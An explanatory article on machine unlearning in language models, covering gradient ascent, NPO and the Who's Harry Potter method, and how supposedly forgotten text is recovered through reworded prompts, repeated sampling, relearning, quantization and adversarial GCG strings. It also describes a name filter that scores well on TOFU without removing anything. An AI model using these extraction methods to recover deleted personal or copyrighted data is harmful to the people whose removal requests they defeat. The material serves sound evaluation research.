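# Machine unlearning as a remedy for memorized training data

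## What is machine unlearning, and how do the main methods work?

Machine unlearning removes selected training data, or its effects, from a trained machine learning model. In language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the usual targets are personal details that someone wants deleted and copyrighted text that its owner wants removed. The goal is to remove this material while preserving the model's other abilities, at a small fraction of the cost of training a new model. The general idea is older than these chatbots, but most methods for removing particular passages from language models date from 2022 or later.

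A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, so that the tokens that actually come next in the training text get high probabilities. Most documents have only a diffuse effect on the weights, but some affect them so strongly that the model can reproduce the text almost exactly. Researchers call this memorization. Extraction means deliberately getting a model to output memorized text, usually by giving it the start of a passage and letting it continue.

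A long match is strong evidence of memorization because it would otherwise be improbable. Even if a model gave each of 50 tokens a 90 percent chance, the whole run would appear only about once in 200 attempts. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorized most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was an exception, producing nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given its first few words. Short matches are weaker evidence. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) had OLMo 2 32B complete Wikipedia passages. The model reproduced ten-token endings from outside its training data about 24 percent as often as endings from inside it, so a fair share of the apparent memorization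 was just predictable text.

Deleting a memorized passage from a model is hard because the weights have no separate entry for each document, whereas a text file on a computer corresponds to a particular set of 1s and 0s. According to Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, even the people who build a model typically don't know where in it a given piece of information is stored. The dependable alternative is to retrain the model from scratch without the passage. The original training of Llama 2 7B, a small model, took more than 184,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). A developer that receives a steady stream of deletion requests cannot spend that much computing time on each one.

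In the standard statement of the problem, the forget set is the training data to be removed, and the retain set is all the rest. The retrained model is what a developer would get by training from the start on the retain set alone. An unlearning method tries to make the original model behave like the retrained model without doing the retraining. It should therefore leave a forgotten sentence with the probability the retrained model would give it, which is not zero. A model that had never been trained on the Harry Potter books would still write fluent English about a boy called Harry, and would sometimes predict the books' next word correctly. Stricter, formal definitions of deletion also exist, and matter mainly for legal duties.

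In practice, even the forget set is uncertain, because a song's lyrics can be scattered across many documents. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) reports stretches of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents of a single training corpus. Elsewhere on the web, the lyrics appear in a Python file and in a newspaper's review of a sandwich. Most research assumes that the forget set already contains the right text.

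### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers a quantity called the loss, which for a single token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The loss is near zero when *p* is near 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. Training works by gradient descent, a long series of small changes to the weights, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, proposed simply running this backward on the forget set. Their method, gradient ascent, changes the weights so as to raise

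$$-\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

the total loss over the tokens of the passage, where each token's probability depends on the tokens before it.

They tried it on GPT-Neo, a family of open models, with passages of 200 tokens known to be easy to extract. They stopped when the model completed the passages no better than text it had never seen. For the largest version, with 2.7 billion weights, the share of tokens it predicted correctly fell from 93.4 to 31.0 percent after it unlearned 32 passages. Its average accuracy on nine benchmarks fell only from 52.3 to 51.9 percent. The smallest version lost much more of its ability, and its score on dialogue tasks dropped from 9.4 to 2.6. Removing 128 passages at once damaged every version, including the largest, but removing the same passages in four batches of 32 did almost no harm. In one example, the 1.3-billion-weight model had reproduced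 a publisher's list of addresses in full before unlearning. Afterward, it got about 3 percent of the continuation right and then produced nonsense about "levels".

The loss explains both the success and the fragility. A model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If *p* is the probability of the correct token, the slope of −log *p* with respect to that token's logit has size 1 − *p*. Memorized text has *p* close to 1, so gradient ascent starts slowly. At *p* = 0.99 the slope's size is only 0.01, and at *p* = 0.5 it is 0.5. By the time *p* has dropped to 0.001, the text is practically gone, but the slope's size is 0.999 and stays near that value if training continues.

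The loss also has no upper limit. It is 4.6 at *p* = 0.01 and 13.8 at one in a million, and another step can always raise it. The model uses the same weights for all other text, so these pointless later steps wreck it. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result catastrophic collapse, in which general performance quickly falls to zero and the output turns to gibberish.

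The usual restraint is a second term that does ordinary training on the retain set. The optimizer then minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\log p_\theta] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[-\log p_\theta],$$

where E stands for an average and λ sets the weight of the second part. A step that damages general language now raises the retain loss, which counts against it. Researchers call this version gradient difference. Another variant penalizes the model for drifting away from the original model's predictions on the retain set, measured by KL divergence, a standard gauge of how far apart two probability distributions are.

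A retain term helps, but it has to counteract a forget term that can fall without limit. Zhang and colleagues measured this on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors are fictitious, a researcher can teach them to a model by fine-tuning (a short round of further training) and can feasibly make a true retrained model for comparison. When the task was to forget 1 percent of the data, gradient ascent reached its best result at the sixth step and then deteriorated drastically, with or without the retain term. A developer could stop early, as Jang and colleagues did, but the right moment varied from case to case with no pattern that Zhang and colleagues could find.

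### Negative preference optimization

Their own proposal, usually shortened to NPO, changes the forget term so that it loses force as it succeeds. It adapts a method for training chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats the forget set as rejected answers and does without the preferred ones. The loss is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

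where π_θ is the probability that the current model gives to the forget-set text, π_ref is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. At the outset the two probabilities are equal and their ratio is 1. As the text becomes unlikely the ratio approaches 0, the logarithm approaches log 1, and the loss approaches zero. Unlike gradient ascent, it has a floor.

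The same thing is visible in the size of each step. Write *r* for the ratio. The NPO gradient for a piece of text is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}.$$

With β = 1, this weight starts at 1, falls to 0.18 when the text has become ten times less likely, and falls to about 0.002 when it has become a thousand times less likely. A smaller β delays the fading, so at β = 0.1, text that is ten times less likely still gets a weight of 0.89. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. NPO still starts slowly, because a weight of 1 leaves the tiny initial gradient unchanged, but it reduces the drift that follows. For a simplified classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance between the model's weights and their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that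 number under NPO.

On TOFU, with Llama 2 7B and 10 percent of the authors to forget, NPO with a retain term was the only method that came close to the retrained model while keeping most of its general performance. Raising the retain term's weight from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general performance, and the two goals conflicted only above that. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts in it, so the model responds roughly as a retrained model would.

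"Close" has a weak meaning here, though. Forgetting counted as meaningful if a statistical test comparing the two models' outputs gave a p-value above 0.05, meaning that it found no significant difference between them. Failing to find a difference on a few hundred questions does not show that there is none. The model had also learned the invented biographies through brief fine-tuning, which may make them easier to remove than a famous book that appeared in many forms during its main training.

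### Who's Harry Potter?

Gradient ascent and NPO both make the forgotten text less likely but don't specify what the model should produce instead. Eldan and Russinovich, working at Microsoft, had taken up this problem some months before NPO appeared. Their paper, *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), tried to remove the Harry Potter books from Llama 2 7B.

They had two objections to gradient ascent. First, most tokens in a novel can be predicted from a knowledge of English. If the books contain the sentence "Hello. My name is Harry", penalizing the model for predicting "Harry" removes little of its information about the novels and mostly damages its ability to predict what follows "my name is". Second, after a phrase such as "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the model gives almost all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". Pushing down "Ron" takes many steps because its probability starts so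 high, and then "Hermione" becomes the most likely token.

They wanted a generic prediction for every position in the text, meaning the token that a model not trained on the books would have produced. They combined two ways of estimating it.

The first begins, oddly, by training a copy of the model further on the books. This reinforced model leans toward Harry Potter with hardly any prompting, and continues "The scar on his" with "forehead". Tokens whose logits rise during the extra training are therefore the ones tied to the books, and the method marks them down:

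$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

Each *v* is the full list of logits for the next token. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so only increases count. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. Take the prompt "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw", with invented logits for three candidates:

| Next token | Baseline | Reinforced | Increase | Generic logit |
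|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 10 | 12 | 2 | 10 − 5 × 2 = 0 |
| Hermione | 9 | 11 | 2 | 9 − 5 × 2 = −1 |
| people | 6 | 5.5 | 0 | 6 − 5 × 0 = 6 |

The highest generic logit belongs to "people", which becomes the new label for that position.

This fails in some cases. If the extra training raised "Hermione" but lowered "Ron" from 10 to 9.8, "Ron" would keep its 10 and remain the top prediction. When a prompt already names a main character, the book's continuation is often so probable that further training hardly changes it.

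The second way changes the text. Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 list the distinctive expressions in passages of the books and suggest ordinary substitutes, which produced a dictionary of about 1,500 entries. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". They then gave the translated passages to the original model and recorded its predictions. The model tends to predict "magic" after "Harry Potter studies", but an unknown name in his place doesn't particularly point to that word.

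Without a correction, the method would teach the model to change a recurring name partway through a passage, as in "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Jon'". To prevent this, the method leaves repeated terms out of the loss after their first appearance in a block of text, and lowers the scores of substitutes for terms that have already appeared.

In the full procedure, the baseline logits for each block of 512 tokens come from the original model reading the translated text, and the reinforced logits come from the reinforced model reading the real text. The formula combines them, and the top-scoring token becomes the label. The original model then gets about 150 steps of ordinary training, with the real text as input and the new labels as the correct answers. In one passage where the characters "directed their wands", the label in place of "wands" is "gaze". Because this training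 minimizes the loss, the loss cannot grow without limit as it does in gradient ascent.

The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour. To measure what the model still knew, Eldan and Russinovich wrote 300 prompts designed to draw out knowledge of the books and scored the completions, counting details unique to the series five times as heavily as general wizardry. This familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model now described a British actor, writer and director. Its scores on seven common benchmarks each fell, by at most 2.6 percentage points. Using only the reinforced model left the familiarity score far too high, and using only the dictionary could match the low score only with larger losses on most of the benchmarks.

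The model still leaked a few details from the books. It included "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools, attributing it to an invented series called "Harry Hex", and supplied "Mudblood" as the wizarding insult. Eldan and Russinovich warned that their evaluation could be "blind to more adversarial means of extracting information", such as inspecting the probabilities of individual tokens, and they published the model so that others could attack it, which others did. They also doubted that the method would carry over easily to non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names to replace. Because they had no access to Llama 2's training data, they could not compare the result with a model retrained without the books. A low familiarity score shows that the model stopped answering these 300 prompts with material from the books, but it is much weaker evidence about what the weights still contain.

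### The methods in use in 2026

These three methods have been superseded to different degrees. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research through August 2026, lists *Who's Harry Potter?* in its table of benchmarks but not in its table of methods. Gradient ascent is still very common, though often as a baseline. NPO remains one of the survey's representative methods. Researchers tend to compare new methods with much the same few baselines, and *TULIP* (2026) is typical in using gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and RMU.

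SimNPO simplifies NPO by dropping the comparison with the original model and instead dividing a text's log-probability by the text's length. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the weights so that forget-set text produces internal activations (the numbers passed from one layer to the next) close to a fixed random direction, while activations on retain-set text stay near their original values. RMU was designed to remove hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons, rather than memorized passages.

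The best method depends on which outcomes are measured. In a matched comparison on TOFU that Xu and colleagues review, RMU suppressed memorized content more than SimNPO did but also reduced the model's general ability more, and SimNPO had the higher combined score for memorization, privacy and utility. Gradient difference also suppressed its targets strongly, but it scored poorly on privacy because the resulting model behaved differently from the reference model. If privacy is excluded from the combined score, gradient difference ranks above SimNPO.

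Jha and colleagues ran a test closer to the copyright problem, asking models to stop reproducing 50 songs and books while continuing to reproduce others. They included UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own logits, somewhat like the Harry Potter labels. When the forget set came from a keyword search of a training corpus, as it might in practice, on average SimNPO removed 10.5 percent of the extractable passages, RMU 32.8 percent and UNDIAL 98.2 percent. But UNDIAL also removed 83.5 percent of the extractable passages in works the models were meant to keep. When given the exact target passages, SimNPO removed 100 percent of them, along with 84.9 percent of the passages in the other works. None of the combinations they tried removed the requested works and left the others alone, although losing the ability to recite a song does little harm in itself, and UNDIAL left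 general abilities largely intact when it had the exact passages.

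## How has supposedly forgotten text been recovered?

Researchers usually test forgetting with a fixed list of questions. An unlearned model should fail those about the forget set and still answer the rest. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82 percent followed this design. Such a test covers only the listed questions and the model's current weights. Supposedly forgotten material has come back when people reworded the questions, trained the model a little more, or merely compressed it.

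TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, is one of the most common of these tests, and usually requires a model to forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors. Researchers now give each method three scores between 0 and 1, for removing memorization, remaining useful, and privacy, as in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (Cai, Choi and colleagues, 2026). The privacy score depends on membership inference, which tests whether an item was in a model's training data. It is high if the unlearned model gets the same results on this test as a model that never saw the forgotten authors. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is close to zero if any of them is. In that paper, gradient difference scored 0.99 for removing memorization but 0.00 for privacy, and so 0.00 overall. The comparison model, which had never seen the forgotten authors, scored only 0.35 for removal,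 presumably because a fluent model can guess parts of the answers.

MUSE, another benchmark, uses real text, with BBC news articles in one half and the Harry Potter novels in the other. Researchers first fine-tune a model on the text to make sure the model has memorized it, then try to make the model forget it. MUSE scores wording and facts separately, since a model might forget the sentences of a novel but keep the plot. For the verbatim score, the model continues a passage from its opening, and MUSE measures how much the wording overlaps with the real continuation, on a scale up to 100. The knowledge score uses the same measure to compare the model's answers to questions about the content with the correct answers.

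*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports verbatim scores on the novels of 99.8 for the original model and 14.3 for a model fine-tuned without them. Unlearning should therefore lower the score to about 14, not to zero.

### Changed questions

Eldan and Russinovich had tested their Harry Potter model on 300 prompts. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, found traces of the books with ten. Two of the ten answers mentioned Harry Potter by name, and two more came close. Asked what a muggle is, the model referred to a "harry harris series". Asked again in the same words, it placed the term in the Harry Potter books but credited them to Terry Pratchett. Asked about "he who shall not be named", it gave the name of a video-game villain, Voldemar Grunther.

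None of this is text from the novels, and ten informal prompts are too few to estimate how often the model leaks Harry Potter content, but they are enough to refute the claim that the method had effectively erased its ability to recall that content. Thaker and colleagues cite another retest, in which the same model accurately answered multiple-choice questions about the books. The unlearning had used running text, and switching to multiple-choice questions was enough to bypass it.

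Thaker and colleagues made an equally mild change to TOFU by putting two of its questions into one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about an author the model should still know. A model trained without the forgotten author invented an answer about that author and answered the other question correctly, which is the ideal behavior. A model unlearned by preference optimization, which here means training it to refuse, declined to answer either question. A model using a method called ECO named both authors correctly, including the forgotten one.

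ECO failed because it only suppresses output. It trains a separate classifier to recognize questions about the forget set, and garbles those questions before the model processes them. The facts remain in the weights, so the model answers normally when the classifier misses such a question. On most of the paired prompts, though, models failed to give answers they should have given. The experiment is stronger evidence that unlearned models behave differently from retrained ones than that forgotten facts are easy to recover.

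Thaker and colleagues also showed that a system can score well on TOFU without removing anything from the model. They wrote a filter that searches each question and answer for a forgotten author's full name and, if it finds one, returns an apology instead of the answer. The filter blocked every forget-set question in the 1 and 5 percent tasks and 99.7 percent in the 10 percent task, with no loss on the retained authors.

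Even the original questions can bring back an answer if someone asks them often enough. Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. Chatbots normally sample instead, so less probable tokens also appear. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, proposed a score for this:

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\right]$$

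*S*<sub>j</sub> is the score of the *j*th answer, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a complete one, so leak@*k* is the expected score of the most revealing of *k* answers. If each answer either leaks completely or not at all, and leaks with probability *p*, leak@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. At *p* = 5 percent, greedy decoding may never reveal the fact, but at least one of 16 samples reveals it 56 percent of the time, and at least one of 64 does 96 percent of the time.

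Leakage rose sharply with *k* for almost every method on TOFU, MUSE's news articles and a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, partly because the first token of a memorized answer is the hardest to recover. Once sampling produces that token, the model often generates the rest with high confidence. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, so greedy scores understate the leakage but still show which methods leak less.

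Some of these leaks are lucky guesses. In one example, the forgotten fact is that bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, became route 669. Models unlearned with gradient difference and NPO both produced "669" at least once in 64 attempts, but so did the retrained model. A leak rate is therefore informative only when compared with the retrained model's rate. Reisizadeh and colleagues also proposed a fix that repeatedly samples from the model during unlearning and adds the most revealing answers to the forget set. On TOFU, it kept leakage near zero even with 128 samples. The result was weaker on the news articles, where the method beat the others at most values of *k*.

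### Relearning

Relearning is further training that brings forgotten content back. Anyone with the model's weights can try it, and so can customers of a company that offers fine-tuning. If the new training data contains the forgotten text, success is hard to interpret, because even a model that had never seen the text could learn it from that data. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore kept the answers out of the training data in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*

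Researchers taught TOFU's invented authors to a small model, Phi-1.5, and used gradient ascent to remove ten of them. They then trained the model on relearning data that mentioned only one book by each of the ten, and tested whether it could name the others. For one author, the data mentioned "Promise by the Seine" but not "Le Petit Sultan". Before relearning, the model gave the second title as "Tensor Law". After 30 steps of relearning, it got the title right. After 48 steps, it answered "Promise by the River Algiers" because it had started to imitate the relearning data.

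The success rate was 40 percent after 30 steps and 20 percent after 60. As a control, Hu and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Phi-1.5 on the relearning data alone, and it never produced a missing title. The data could not have supplied the titles, so they must have survived in the unlearned model. Recovery exceeded 70 percent when unlearning by gradient ascent had been brief, and became harder as the ascent continued. These percentages are rough because the test included only ten authors.

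A second experiment is closer to the copyright problem. Hu and colleagues made a Llama 2 7B chat model memorize eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then unlearned them. They then retrained the model on an essay by GPT-4 about Harry, Ron and Hermione that contained no text from the excerpt. The model's overlap with the real text rose well above its level after unlearning, most clearly when the unlearning method was gradient ascent or NPO. Given a sentence that breaks off at "his best friends Ron and", the relearned model supplied the next 18 words exactly. It did not always succeed, and one prompt produced garbled text about Harry's owl from another part of the excerpt.

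Hu and colleagues offer an explanation for how retraining on a character sketch can restore a sentence the sketch doesn't contain. The losses used in gradient ascent and NPO make each token less likely but may leave the associations between tokens largely intact. If relearning makes one token likely again, the others can follow. They tested this with lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". The pair came back in 100 percent of tests if it had occurred seven times in the original lists, 97 percent if five times, 23 percent if three times, and zero if once. Famous books are probably among the easier texts to recover, because their characters appear together so often.

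Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, tried to make the forgetting harder to undo. Ordinary unlearning finds weights at which the forget loss is low (low now meaning well forgotten), but a small change to those weights may send it back up. Their method, sharpness-aware minimization, looks for weights whose whole neighborhood has a low loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)\right]$$

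Here θ is the weights, ℓ<sub>f</sub> and ℓ<sub>r</sub> are the forget and retain losses, and δ is any change to the weights of size at most ρ. Each training step first shifts the weights by ρ in the direction that undoes the forgetting fastest, which in effect simulates a small relearning attack. It then computes the forgetting update at the shifted weights and applies it to the unshifted ones.

The defense offers modest protection. On the MUSE books, NPO reduced the verbatim score from 99.6 to 0 with or without the defense. Relearning on samples from the forget set then raised it to 67.5 without the defense and 58.4 with it. On the news articles, the scores after relearning were 56.6 and 51.5, compared with only 58.3 for the original model. A larger ρ lowered the books score after relearning to 53.0, but knowledge of the retain set, which NPO had already cut from 67.0, fell from 35.5 to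 23.9.

The defense worked better when the attacker had little data. An unlearned model answered 26 percent of questions about hazardous biology correctly. Relearning on 20 samples raised that to 43 percent without the defense but only 30 percent with it. With 60 samples, accuracy rose to 63 percent without the defense and 55 percent with it.

How well an unlearned model resists relearning also depends on the attacker's data. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares relearning on retain data, on forget data and on both together on the TOFU benchmark. Training on both recovered the most for every unlearning method, and some models that resisted retain data alone recovered most of the forgotten content when forget data was added. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's score from 78.9 to 0, and relearning restored it almost fully, to 78.2. When the attacker trains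 on the forgotten data itself, such a result may not show that the content was still in the model.

### Quantization

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that quantization can accidentally reverse unlearning. Quantization stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and computing power, and people who run open models on modest hardware use it routinely. It requires none of the forgotten data, no training and no specially written prompt. The researchers tested gradient ascent and NPO, each alone and with either of two retain terms (ordinary training on the retain set or the KL penalty). Models unlearned with a retain term kept an average of 21 percent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after quantization to 4 bits.

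The verbatim scores on the Harry Potter books show the pattern:

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, KL term | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Gradient ascent, retain-set training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO, KL term | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO, retain-set training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

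At full precision, gradient ascent with the KL term appears to work, because its score of 13.0 is close to the retrained model's 14.3. At 4 bits it scores 75.6, most of the way to the 85.3 that the original model gets at the same precision. The retrained model stays near 14, so quantization does not create knowledge of the novels. Quantization also restores much of the knowledge that unlearning had damaged in the retain set, raising that score from 33.7 to 51.3, about the same as the quantized original's 50.5.

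The size of the effect varied by unlearning method. Gradient ascent with retain-set training reached only 17.9 on wording, barely above the retrained model, although its knowledge score rose from 2.9 to 33.7. Gradient ascent without retain-set training stayed at zero throughout, but that model had also lost all its useful knowledge. On the news articles, two more sophisticated ways of rounding to 4 bits gave much the same results as simple rounding.

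The cause is the rounding. Quantization to *N* bits replaces each weight *w* in a block with the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 200 (real weights are far smaller, but only the proportions matter). At 4 bits the rounding step is 200/8 = 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. At 8 bits the step is 200/128, or about 1.56. If unlearning moves a weight from 10 to 11, both values round to 0 at 4 bits, and the change disappears. At 8 bits, 10 rounds to 9.4 and 11 rounds to 10.9, so the change survives. If weights are spread evenly within the steps, a change of 1 alters the rounded value of 1/25 of them at 4 bits, or 4 percent, and 1/1.56 of them at 8 bits, or 64 percent. The other 96 percent of the weights in the 4-bit model have the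 same values they would have had without unlearning.

Unlearning methods keep changes to the weights small so that the model remains useful. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, is typically 0.00001 or less in these benchmarks, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 8B with a peak rate of 0.0003. A retain term keeps the weights even closer to their old values. Rounding the weights can easily erase such small changes and undo the forgetting.

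Zhang, Wang and colleagues proposed fixing this by making larger changes to fewer parts of the network. Their method, SURE, measures how strongly the forget loss depends on each module, such as an attention head (a component that relates tokens to one another). It then updates only the top few percent of modules, with a learning rate at least five times the usual one. For gradient ascent with the KL term, this reduced the 4-bit verbatim score on the books from 75.6 to 16.4, close to the retrained model's score. Knowledge of the retain set at 4 bits also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. With retain-set training instead of the KL term, the verbatim score dropped to zero, but the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2 at full precision.

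SURE was also better at removing wording than facts. With NPO and the KL term, it cut the 4-bit verbatim score from 70.9 to 16.1, but the score for knowledge of the novels rose from 34.2 to 36.9. Zhang, Wang and colleagues say the method is very sensitive to its settings.

Two years later, the standard methods still have this problem. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports the same failure at 4 bits on Llama 2 7B, and *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) finds that 4-bit models generally retain more memorized content than 8-bit ones. *DurableUn* (2026) tests seven methods on TOFU by training a small set of add-on weights and leaving the main weights unchanged. Quantization to 8 bits recovered nothing. At 4 bits, gradient difference, which had forgotten the most, showed the largest relative recovery. Its accuracy on the forget set rose about 19-fold, though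 only from 0.8 to roughly 15 percent. The effect was specific to this setup, and models behaved differently when the add-on weights were merged into the main ones.

Some newer methods hold up better under quantization. The method in *KUDA* (2026), which alters the model's internal activations as RMU does, showed no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, though the model lost some general ability at 4. MASC, from *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), also kept memorization on MUSE low at 4 bits. Two of its four scores got worse, by 4.7 and 9.4 points, and the other two improved or barely moved. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) takes the same approach as Fan and colleagues, seeking a broad region of low forget loss so that the weights stay inside it after rounding. This is easier against quantization than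 against relearning, because rounding doesn't depend on the forgotten text, while an attacker who trains on related data pushes the weights toward reproducing it.

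## Does recovery prove that the model still held the data?

If an unlearned model correctly names the birthplace of an author it was supposed to forget, the birthplace may still have been in the weights. But the attack may have supplied it, through further training or clues in a prompt, or the model may have guessed.

Researchers can test whether the unlearned model still held the data by running the same attack on a control model that never saw the forget set. Any of the forget set that the control produces must come from the attack or from guesswork. If an attack succeeds 75 percent of the time on the unlearned model and 10 percent of the time on the control, most of the recovered content was in the weights. If it succeeds 70 percent of the time on the control, it provides almost no evidence about what unlearning left behind. The best control is the retrained model, because it has had the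 same training on everything else, including the style of the questions. Quantization is easier to interpret than other attacks because rounding the weights adds no information about the forget set.

### Retraining on independent facts

The strongest evidence that content survives comes from an attack that should fail if the content is gone. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949 instead, and that all the training data gave that year. If unlearning has removed the date, the final weights should be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

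$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where *Y* is the answer to the question, θ is the original model's weights and *U* is the unlearning method. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If 1948 and 1949 are equally likely at the outset, weights that settle the question carry one bit about *Y*, and weights that leave it at fifty-fifty carry none. The definition only suits facts that are practically impossible to guess.

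Nobody can calculate this directly for a language model, since it would mean training many models on alternative histories. Deeb and Roger estimate it with sets of 785 facts that reveal little about one another. For example, a set might include the facts that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. They unlearn all the facts in a set, retrain the model on 628 of them, and test it on the other 157. The retraining shouldn't teach the model the answers it is tested on, but it can undo a general tendency to withhold answers. If the model now gets them right, unlearning had only hidden them.

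They tested this on Llama 3 8B with three kinds of information from its pretraining (its main training): dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions and hazardous knowledge. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each adjusted so that the model lost no more than 5 percent of its accuracy on retained material. After retraining, the unlearned models scored at least 88 percent as high as the original model did after the same retraining.

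Guessing inflates that figure a little, because the questions had four options. If the original model scored 80 percent, an unlearned model with an 88 percent recovery rate would score 70.4 percent. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from both scores leaves 45.4 out of 55, or about 83 percent, so most of the knowledge had survived. Even when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on retained material fell to 25 percent, retraining still brought the event dates back.

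The result was different for facts that the model had learned by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger invented names, gave them random birth years and fine-tuned the model on them. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was below 35 percent after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. Since the original model cannot score above 100 percent, the models unlearned with those two methods must have answered fewer than 35 percent of the questions correctly. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2 percent after the same retraining. With a margin of error of up to 5.5 points, these results do not clearly show that any birthdays were left after those two methods.

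An earlier version of this experiment had the opposite result. Some names had accidentally been listed with more than one birthday, and when Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicate names, most of the birthdays no longer came back.

Deeb and Roger checked that their retraining attack could recover birthdays that a model still held. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the first half still held the information. Unlearning reduced accuracy to 35 percent, and the attack raised it to 83 percent. They caution that the attack could still miss facts if unlearning hid each one in a different part of the model, so a failed attack does not prove that the facts are gone.

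The birthdays are only one dataset, but they support the suspicion that content learned in fine-tuning, such as TOFU's biographies, is easier to remove than a book learned in pretraining.

### Attacks that supply the answer

Deeb and Roger's argument depends on the facts being independent. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on questions about some of TOFU's invented authors helps it answer questions about others, even though the authors have nothing to do with one another. They trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions, and its accuracy on held-out questions about other authors rose significantly. Phi-1.5 is older than TOFU, so it had no memory of these authors to recover. It must have learned patterns in the questions, perhaps in how the right answers differ from the wrong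 ones.

A perfectly unlearned model could therefore appear to retain the forget set after training on retained authors. This doesn't overturn the relearning experiment by Hu and colleagues, because their control never produced a missing book title, and writing a title is harder than picking one of four options. Deeb and Roger also have a control for their birthdays, but not for the pretraining facts. One would be hard to find, because almost any capable model has been trained on text about the same events, so their 88 percent result depends on how carefully they selected the facts.

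Prompts can supply information too. Feng and colleagues examined an attack called Enhanced GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that makes an unlearned model answer whatever question follows. In earlier work, a 100-token string had raised a model's accuracy to nearly 55 percent on about 1,300 questions about hazardous biology. Each token is one of about 32,000 possibilities, so the string can carry

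$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 1{,}500\text{ bits}.$$

Specifying one of four options takes two bits, so the correct answers amount to about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. In principle, the string was long enough to encode every answer it seemed to recover.

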